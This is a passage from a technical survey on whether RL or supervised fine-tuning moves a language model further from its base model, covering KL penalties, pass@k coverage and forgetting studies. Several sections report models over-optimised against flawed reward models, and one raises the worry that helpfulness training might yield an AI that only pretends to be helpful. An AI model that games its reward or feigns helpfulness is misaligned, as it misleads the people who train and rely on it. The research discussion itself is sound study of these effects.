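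The number of bits also doesn't directly measure how much behaviour changes. For example, an instruction to answer in French takes a few bytes but alters nearly every token. A short program does show that the model's weights already held most of what the task required, which is the main claim of the selection view.

### Which reading this evidence supports

Even its supporters' figures contradict the strict version of this view. A base model with a plain template scored 2.90, while its SFT version scored 4.46, and the largest differences between base and tuned models come at the start of an answer, where they determine what kind of text follows. The evidence for selection is strong for style, for the tendency to answer at all, and for facts the model can already recall. It is weaker for mathematics. A short prompt brings out much of the ability, but the highest scores need far more examples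 or far more bits, and none of these studies tested whether the base model's own samples already contained the extra correct answers.

None of this shows that SFT preserves the base model's behaviour better than RL does, because RL models pass the same tests. The share of shifted tokens in Llama-2-chat, which was trained with RLHF, was at most about three percentage points higher than in the SFT models. That difference might come from the training data, and it includes the effect of Llama-2-chat's own SFT stage. Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that models trained with RLVR also match their base models closely at most token positions. Yet putting a small fraction of the RL model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gain in performance, and putting a few base-model tokens into the RL model's answers removed it. A low share of shifted tokens is therefore not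 specific to SFT, and it doesn't show that the final answers agree.

The character account doesn't distinguish supervised fine-tuning from RL either. Marks and colleagues apply it to all training after pretraining, including training that reinforces good responses. Jozdien tentatively thought that RL would not change this account much "for a long time", though strong enough RL might eventually produce something different in kind.

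One comparison in Chen and colleagues' results seems to favour SFT, but the gap may reflect the amount and content of the training more than the method. Besides Llama-2-chat, they tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 tuned only on the 1,000 LIMA examples. This model stayed much nearer its base than the chat model did on two measures. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, against 23.0% for the chat model, and its toxicity score rose from 0.77 to 0.86, while the chat model's was zero. However, only 13 of the LIMA examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, whereas Meta had put the chat model through a full programme of SFT and RLHF. Only experiments that give SFT and RL the same starting model and the same task can separate the effect of the method from that of the amount and content of training.

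## The view that reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its base

The argument that RL moves a model further from its base starts from the two training objectives. A fully successful SFT run makes the model write like its examples. RL uses a reward that can score any string of tokens, and training makes the highest-scoring strings more likely, whether or not anyone would write them.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without a KL penalty the objective is just the average reward. Suppose a reward model scores one summary at 0.90 and an equally readable one at 0.89. A model that writes each half the time averages 0.895, while one that always writes the first averages 0.90, so the best policy never writes the second. A perfect reward or perfect exploration would not help, because the optimum would still be the single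 best-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which models trained for reward alone became less fluent and less varied.

The argument is weaker for RLVR, because an automatic check gives every correct answer the same score. Any mixture of correct answers is then optimal, whether the model collapses onto one of them or keeps them all in the base model's proportions.

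### Models trained too hard against a reward

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post, describes two early OpenAI models that show what can happen in practice. Most of the post is about a third model, text-davinci-002, which turned out not to have been trained with RLHF.

The first case comes second-hand from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. He told the post's author that the company had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The prompts all came from a dataset of fiction, and whatever the prompt, the continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model ended the current story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

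In the second case, OpenAI's researchers published summaries of posts from a Reddit advice forum, written by a model that they had over-optimised against a reward model for summary quality. The summaries all followed one fixed template, which included the misspellings "postponees" and "negatively effecting" and the apparently invented word "thoghtwise".

The two models departed from their bases in different ways. A base model can write a wedding scene, so the first model's base could have produced any one of its stories under a suitable prompt. RL mainly changed how often such stories appeared, which contradicts the strict reading of the claim but not the selection reading. The second model's misspelt template is harder to explain as selection, because a base model gives that combination of errors almost no probability unless the prompt already contains it. The template most likely succeeded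 because of a flaw in the reward model.

Written reasoning can drift in a similar way, because RLVR usually scores only the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which it had trained by RL directly from a base model, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measured a less visible change. They sampled 32 answers to each mathematics question from a model trained with ProRL, a method for unusually long RL training. After training, the entropy of the model's final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66, but the average entropy of its next-token distributions had risen from 0.44 to 0.52. The model had become less predictable from one token to the next while settling on fewer answers. In three other RLVR models both figures fell, so RL has no single effect on the variety of written reasoning.

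### RL with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update

The main reply to the collapse argument is that RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which makes the optimum a reweighted version of the reference model $\pi_0$. For one prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_0(y) + \log Z]$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms that contain $\pi_0$:

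$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the trained model $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states and describes it as a known result in control theory.

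The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues take $\pi_0$ as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. On this view, RL with a KL penalty produces the answers one would expect from the base model, given that those answers are good by the reward's standard.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the evidence. Because $\exp(r/\beta)$ equals $\exp(r)$ raised to the power $1/\beta$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.02 has the same effect as counting the evidence fifty times. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the evidence overwhelms the prior and the collapse returns.

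A weak penalty guarantees little. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that solved a problem once in 10,000 attempts would then solve it 69% of the time, while one that solved it once in 100 million attempts would reach only 0.02%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Taken as $\beta$ in this formula, it allows a factor of about $10^{434}$, enough to make almost any answer the base model could write nearly certain. At that strength the theorem barely limits how far RL can move the model, and the practical limit is what the model happens to sample during training.

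Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works more because of the KL penalty than because of reward maximisation, since RL degenerates without the penalty and other methods that minimise a divergence do well without RL. They acknowledge that the optimum may be a distribution that no neural network of the given kind can represent. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments, and that it is little help in choosing training settings.

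### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

The Bayesian result matters to some safety researchers because they want a fine-tuned model to remain a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained model as a predictor of the world whose information is limited to what its data-collection process captured. A user "conditions" such a model by fixing an observation and asking what would follow. For example, the user could specify that a researcher is starting a project and ask for the results a year later.

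They want a predictor partly because users can steer it towards predicting different things, such as the work of careful humans. They also think prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a model that pursues it than one that pursues some other goal. They imagine that a pure predictor would choose each output to be the best prediction and would not act on the world to make its later predictions easier. Fine-tuning would remove these advantages if it turned the predictor into an agent with goals of its own.

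The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that RLHF leaves the model a predictor, conditioned on something such as "the following text is helpful". In a post based on the paper, Hubinger and colleagues write that RLHF with a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the Bayesian result held in practice. They are unsure that it does, because the result describes training that has converged, and nobody knows how quickly large language models converge. After RL, models also tend to settle on one successful kind of answer and neglect others that may be equally good, whereas a true Bayesian update would keep equally good answers in their original proportions. Hubinger and colleagues see this as a sign that RL models may differ from predictors in other, more worrying ways.

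Even if RLHF conditions the model, developers may not know what it conditions the model on. A reward of 1 when a cat is in the picture corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for beautiful pictures could condition the model on a more beautiful world or on someone trying to please the human rater. Training for helpfulness could likewise lead the model to predict a helpful AI or an AI that pretends to be helpful. One suggested remedy is to ask people for the probability that an output has some property and use its logarithm as the reward, which fits the Bayesian formula directly. Bounding the reward would also limit the size of the update.

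They do not treat the KL penalty as essential. They cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which, at a given distance from the starting model, an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score but not true quality. Stopping the run early might therefore restrain the model about as well.

Hubinger and colleagues expect SFT to preserve a predictor when the fine-tuning data resemble pretraining data. But they expect SFT on the model's own outputs, selected for high scores, to have essentially the same result as an RL update. If so, the source and selection of the text would matter more than which loss the developers used.

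### How few tokens RLVR changes

The token-level study by Qwen Pilot, a team at Alibaba, shows how close an RLVR model can stay to its base model. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions of it. One was trained with DAPO, a recipe with no KL penalty and loose limits on each update, and the other with the stricter SimpleRL. Each RLVR model answered problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. At every token position, the team compared its next-token distribution with the base model's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that ranges from 0 to about 0.69.

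The DAPO model showed almost no divergence from the base model at more than 83% of positions in its answers, and SimpleRL showed almost none at over 98%. An SFT version of the same base model diverged at many more positions. Where the RL models did diverge clearly, they mostly reordered options that were already likely under the base model. At those positions, the DAPO model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time, and only about 5% of its first choices had a probability below 0.01 under the base model.

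A small number of changed tokens could still matter a great deal, so the team tested their effect by swapping tokens between the two models. One model generated an answer, but wherever the divergence passed a threshold, the team drew the next token from the other model. They measured average accuracy as they raised the number of swaps allowed. The token counts below exclude swaps in which both models produced the same token.

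| RL recipe | Base alone | RL alone | Base with RL tokens | RL with base tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8.2% | 25.5% | over 25%, with 38 tokens (3.9% of the answer) | under 8.3%, with 29 tokens (5%) |
| DAPO | 8.2% | 44.8% | over 44%, with 280 tokens (7.8%) | under 8.5%, with 173 tokens (10.1%) |

Swapping in 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy on the following year's competition from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above the RL model's own 12.7%. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain came from many of them.

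The swaps are strong evidence that RLVR builds on abilities the base model already has, since the base model generated more than 90% of each successful answer. They do not show that the base model would often generate such an answer on its own, because small differences compound over a long text. Sampling many complete answers from the base model would show how often it does.

### Whether the base model could have found the answers

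Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The RL model is better for a user who asks once, although it can no longer solve one of the problems that its base could.

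Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In mathematics, they compared several Qwen2.5 base models and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, giving the base and RL models the same prompt without worked examples. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

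A model that attempts a problem many times can reach the right numerical answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model answered 25 of these correctly and produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24. The RL model also answered 25 correctly, with sound reasoning for 23. Results were similar on programming problems, where solutions must pass a full set of tests and are hard to guess.

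Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the RL model's reasoning was under its base model. On two AIME problems, that reasoning was as probable as the base's own more typical answers. Two problems are too few to support their conclusion that all of an RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base. *Echo Chamber*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, suggests something similar, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite it as evidence that RL can amplify behaviour the model learned earlier.

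The loss of coverage is less uniform than Yue and colleagues' summary suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms, and the resulting models' pass@256 on new problems from the same source as the training problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On the MATH500 benchmark, all six scored slightly above the base model.

A falling average can also hide problems that RL has made solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through a training run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in the run, while a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved.

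They attribute the losses to RL training on problems the model can already solve. A typical run samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model produces. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. RL's objective therefore allows a model to go beyond its base, although the usual choice of training problems works against this.

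### Problems that the starting model never solved

The best-known evidence for this view comes from ProRL, which Nvidia researchers developed to test whether much longer RL could teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested two of its models with up to 16,384 samples per problem. On three kinds of puzzle, including a graph-colouring task, the first model stayed ahead of the starting model at the largest number of samples they report. Across all benchmarks, the second model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics.

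The same model failed on 175 questions that its starting model had solved. In several cases, the starting model already had a skill that seemed new, and training made it more reliable. On another hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

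Whether a problem counts as "never solved" by the base model depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails $n$ independent attempts, its true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 256 failures, or nearly 0.04% after 8,192. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, so RL cannot literally move a model outside its base's range. However, it can make a practically unobtainable answer common. For a user this is a new ability, even if the base model had a minute chance of producing the answer.

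ProRL's results are harder to interpret as evidence about base models because its RL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The newly solved questions show how far RL moved that fine-tuned model, and RL may have been able to teach it to solve some of them only because of the earlier SFT.

Wu and colleagues also compared SFT with the RL recipe DAPO more directly, using each to train the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same dataset. The table gives the results at 256 attempts on Minerva and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

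| Benchmark and method | Base pass@256 | Trained pass@256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, SFT | 63.2% | 66.9% | 28 | 18 |
| Minerva, DAPO | 63.2% | 55.2% | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench, SFT | 78.2% | 81.8% | 49 | 25 |
| OlympiadBench, DAPO | 78.2% | 72.9% | 25 | 61 |

SFT added more solved problems than RL and lost fewer. On the smaller AIME sets the two methods were closer, and DAPO had a net gain on both sets. If "beyond the base" means solving problems the base model could not, these results show the opposite of what is usually claimed. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It scored well above its base at every number of attempts. SFT can teach a model solutions it would never have sampled, whereas RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it.

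### When RL leaves the base model's range

Whether RL produces text that nobody would write depends mostly on the kind of reward. Training hard against a reward model can amplify that model's errors, as probably happened with the misspelt summaries. A reliable check of final answers has fewer errors to amplify, although it does not constrain the style of the reasoning. RL with this kind of reward has mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time.

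A penalty limits the movement only if it is strong and the reference model stays fixed. Adding their weak penalty did not help Yue and colleagues to preserve coverage. It left accuracy on one attempt about the same and made pass@128 much lower. ProRL used a penalty too, but its developers periodically replaced the reference with the current model. If each phase reached its optimum, the second would multiply the already reweighted distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, giving

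$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(m\,r(y)/\beta\big)$$

after $m$ phases. Ten phases would allow as much movement from the original model as a single phase with a penalty one-tenth as strong.

Longer training has so far narrowed models more than it has extended their abilities. In one run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 on new problems fell from 68.3% after 150 steps to 63.9% after 450. In runs without a KL penalty, Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 passes over the training problems raised average accuracy on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. ProRL shows that long training can also add abilities on selected tasks, but it changed several other parts of the training recipe, so the gains cannot be attributed to length alone.

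Whether RL takes a model beyond its base depends on the problems used in training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) concludes from controlled experiments that RL raises pass@128 above the base model's only if pretraining has covered the task lightly and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. This would explain why ProRL's new successes were mostly outside mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily.

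Many RL algorithms cannot learn from problems beyond that edge. Cai and colleagues explain that when every sampled answer fails in GRPO, a common algorithm, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. Chen, Zheng and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on never-solved problems by penalising wrong answers without subtracting the average. Training could then make the sampled errors less likely and leave more probability for all other answers, including any correct ones.

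Cai and colleagues instead used solutions from outside the model. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limit of each model's ability, picked 20 problems near that limit, and ran a little SFT on a teacher's solutions before continuing with RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above that of the five starting models, while ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points. Combining the two methods took the models beyond their starting range, and the new reasoning came from SFT.

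## The view that supervised fine-tuning moves a model further than reinforcement learning

SFT can teach a model solutions that it would never have sampled, so it can also move the model far from its starting point. Several groups have trained the same starting model on the same task with each method, and most found that SFT causes more forgetting of abilities outside the task. If forgetting is a sign of distance, reinforcement learning preserves the base model's behaviour better than SFT does. In 2026, other researchers replied that much of the forgetting came from SFT runs with needlessly large updates.

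### The trade-off between learning and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and choosing calls to software tools. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. SFT and RL used the same prompts, and stronger models supplied the example answers for SFT. For mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept one with the correct final answer for each problem. For the language tasks, RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

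The researchers trained dozens of models and plotted each one's accuracy on the new task against its performance on older benchmarks. They then kept the models within two points of the best available trade-off and fitted a curve for each method. The RL curves were nearly flat, so accuracy on the new task rose with almost no loss on the older benchmarks. The SFT curves fell, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models with modest accuracy on the new task kept some of their older abilities, but the losses grew quickly as accuracy neared its maximum. SFT runs on the chemistry questions with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off.

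### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. This required hundreds of runs, so they built a toy task from two standard image datasets. They first trained a small network on both handwritten digits and clothing, then on digits alone. In the second stage, the network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

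This task, like many language tasks, has many equally good solutions, and an SFT dataset specifies one of them. One dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used the labels 0 and 4 for even digits, and 1 and 5 for odd ones.

When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(starting ‖ tuned) on the digit task, the runs with RL and with both SFT datasets fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for KL in the other direction. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved predicted forgetting less well, with $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.58, as did measures of change in its internal activity, with values of 0.52 to 0.55. In the language models, the fit with KL was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

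Two controls in the toy task test whether forgetting depends on the training method or on the distribution the network is trained toward. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues took the starting network's probabilities for each picture, removed the wrong digits and rescaled the rest. Of all the correct labellings, this one has the smallest KL from the starting network, like the row of the three-answer table that keeps correct answers in their base proportions. SFT on labels drawn from it forgot less than RL did. In the second control, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network on both tasks, within noise. Both controls used the ordinary SFT loss and changed only the data. In this task, SFT therefore preserves the starting network's behaviour better than RL when it uses the best data, but not with most SFT data. The researchers did not run either control in a language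 model, where nobody can compute the ideal distribution over whole answers.

*TMS*, a 2026 paper on a form of SFT that mixes in the model's own earlier outputs, offers a partial reason for the link between KL and forgetting. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores on an old task lie between 0 and 1, the change in the average score satisfies

$$|\Delta| \le \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)}\right]$$

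where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and the average runs over the old task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats on every prompt allows a change of at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. The theorem also concerns movement on the old prompts, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured movement on the new ones. They acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a larger shift on chemistry questions, say, should go with a larger loss in common-sense reasoning.

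### Why on-policy training stays near its starting point

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong ones less likely. To find out which of these matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. A simplified form of RL that reinforces the model's correct answers and ignores its wrong ones behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which like DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, behaved much like SFT. Training on the model's own answers therefore explains the difference between RL and SFT better than training against wrong answers does.

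The stripped-down method makes the reason easiest to follow:

1. The model answers each prompt several times. An answer that it gives once in a thousand attempts rarely appears, so it has little influence on the update.
2. The reward picks out the correct answers. These keep their existing proportions, so they form a sample from the nearest distribution that contains no errors.
3. The update moves the model part of the way towards that distribution. If the model is right half the time, the full distance is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.
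4. The updated model writes the next batch of answers. Once it is right 90% of the time, the remaining distance is 0.11 nats, and at 99% it is 0.01. The pressure to change fades as the model learns the task.

In SFT the data set the target, however unlikely the examples are under the model. Suppose, in the simple model with one adjustable score per answer, that a correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and the average reward is 0.5. A policy-gradient step raises that answer's score in proportion to 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. An SFT step on data that contains only this answer raises it in proportion to 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, about 2,000 times as much at the same learning rate.

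SFT also teaches features of the examples that are unrelated to correctness, such as phrases the teacher uses often. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which each correct class contains several interchangeable outputs. Even if every example is correct, SFT teaches the classifier to favour the outputs that are more common in the examples, and this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. RL rewards all the correct outputs equally, so in the idealised case it does not teach the classifier to favour any of them.

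This reasoning limits the size of each step but not the number of steps, so a long run can still take a model far from where it started, as happened with the OpenAI model that ended every story at a wedding party. If a model initially solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, even the nearest model that always solves it is 6.9 nats away. The proof in *RL's Razor* also assumes a mathematically convenient family of distributions, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form one.

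### A comparison across more models and tasks

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with one to eight billion parameters. Each model learned one of three tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown requires an equation that reaches a target number from a given list. The researchers measured forgetting on the tasks a model had not trained on, as well as on mathematics problems and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and RL used GRPO. The table gives the changes for the two larger models, in percentage points.

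| Starting model and new task | SFT, new task | SFT, other tasks | RL, new task | RL, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

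SFT learned more than RL on IFEval, so its larger gain may account for part of its larger loss there. On Countdown, SFT learned less than RL and still forgot far more. However, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) note in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that the SFT examples released for Countdown contain no reasoning. This may also explain why the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in conversation, measured on AlpacaEval, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, while after RL it was 42.0%. A model trained to reply with only an equation would probably converse poorly even if it had kept its knowledge.

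Chen, Razin and colleagues removed the KL penalty and found similar results in every case except the Llama models on IFEval, so the penalty was not what protected the RL models. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates, which learned less than GRPO but mostly forgot just as little. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less.

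This conclusion seems to conflict with the usual account of KL. SFT's forward KL pushes a model to cover its whole target and RL's reverse KL does not, so one might expect RL to abandon old behaviour sooner. Chen, Razin and colleagues examined this in a simulation using bell curves on a line, with one region standing for old knowledge and another for the new task. They trained each model until it covered 90% of the new region.

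When the model was a single bell curve, SFT kept slightly more of its overlap with the old region than RL did, as expected. SFT lost 0.64 of the overlap and RL lost 0.70, because the one curve had to move or stretch to reach the new region. When the model had two curves, one already on the old region and the other some way from the new one, RL moved the second curve to the new region and barely changed the first. SFT moved probability away from the first curve to cover the new examples, and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. At a lower learning rate, SFT did not learn the new region at all.

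The comparison therefore depends on whether a model can change its behaviour on the new task without changing it elsewhere. Chen, Razin and colleagues think the version with two curves is closer to a real language model. This is plausible, but the simulation can't establish it. When they placed the new region further away, RL began to cause forgetting too.

Their measurements in language models also weaken the case for KL as a universal predictor of forgetting. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(starting ‖ tuned) and forgetting was 0.52 ($R^2$ of about 0.27). RL had both the smallest divergences and the smallest losses, but among SFT runs a larger divergence did not always come with a larger loss. After training on MMLU, one SFT version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while another had a KL of 9.2 and lost 11.9. Answer length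 explains some of the scatter between tasks, but not a reversal like this within one task.

### When a model's own answers are not enough

The SFT version of Qwen with the smaller KL was trained on Qwen's own answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues call this method Self-SFT. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model once, then trained it on the correct ones. Self-SFT often caused severe forgetting. With MMLU as the training task, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers.

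This need not contradict *RL's Razor*. Correct samples from the starting model come from the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues prove is nearest to it, and SFT on such a distribution beat RL in their toy task. But that task has only ten possible answers, so the data can represent the whole distribution. A language model may have thousands of ways to word a correct answer. Suppose there are 1,000, all equally likely, and the data contains five. The SFT loss is then smallest when the model gives only those five, which puts it $\ln(1000/5) \approx 5.3$ nats from the distribution they came from. Training that stops early moves the model only part of the way there.

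Self-SFT also has no examples for prompts on which all five attempts failed. The model might solve some of these later in training, but the solutions would not be added to the data. To match RL's accuracy, developers have to train harder on the examples they have. With a learning rate ten times smaller, Self-SFT forgot less but fell short of that accuracy, even after ten passes over the data.

Fresh samples help with both problems. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the two Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each pass, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. The simplified RL in *RL's Razor* takes this idea to its limit, since it amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model has just written. The effect of SFT therefore depends on how recently the model wrote the answers, as well as on whether it wrote them.

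SFT on the answers produced during an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than the RL run itself, with slightly smaller gains. This is the closest language-model counterpart to the toy control in which SFT copied an RL-trained network. It suggests that the two methods can have similar results when they use similar training text.

### Drift measured from a base model

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, provide more direct evidence because they began with a real base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained it on the same set of mathematics problems with either SFT or RL. For SFT they used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, in one version with its long "thinking" text and in another without. For RL they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

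To measure drift inside the model, the researchers reduced its internal activity on a set of prompts to two main dimensions and calculated how far the average position had moved from the base model's. The non-reasoning tests in the table cover conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and detecting false statements.

| Model | Mathematics, average score | Non-reasoning tests, average score | Internal shift, mathematics | Internal shift, non-reasoning |
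|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7% | 45.7% | 0 | 0 |
| SFT with thinking text | 49.8% | 21.1% | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| SFT without thinking text | 32.3% | 29.0% | 21.4 | 113.7 |
| RL | 53.8% | 53.2% | 8.5 | 36.9 |

The RL model learned the most mathematics and had the smallest internal shift on every kind of prompt. Its next-token probabilities also stayed much closer to the base model's, measured by KL divergence, than the SFT models' did. Huan and colleagues then checked where each generated token ranked among the base model's options, a method earlier researchers had used to argue that fine-tuning is superficial. Few tokens changed rank in the RL model, and those that did were often logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Many more changed rank in the SFT model, including some with no bearing on the problem. This agrees with the token comparisons by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, who also started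 from a base model.

The internal shift is only a rough guide to lost ability. On the non-reasoning prompts, the SFT model with thinking text had moved about as far as the RL model (38.2 against 36.9), yet its average score was less than half as high. Some of the lost score may come from answer format. On the test for false statements, the SFT model scored 2.3%, against 35.7% for the base model, which is so low that it may have stopped giving answers in the form the scoring program required. That would still be a large change in behaviour, but it would not mean the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

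The choice of teacher, the model that writes the SFT examples, also affects the result. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that RL keeps every valid strategy the starting model had, while SFT keeps only those in the examples. In its experiments, SFT on examples from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the teacher's model family. After SFT, the Qwen model even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside the training data.

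### Changes in the weights

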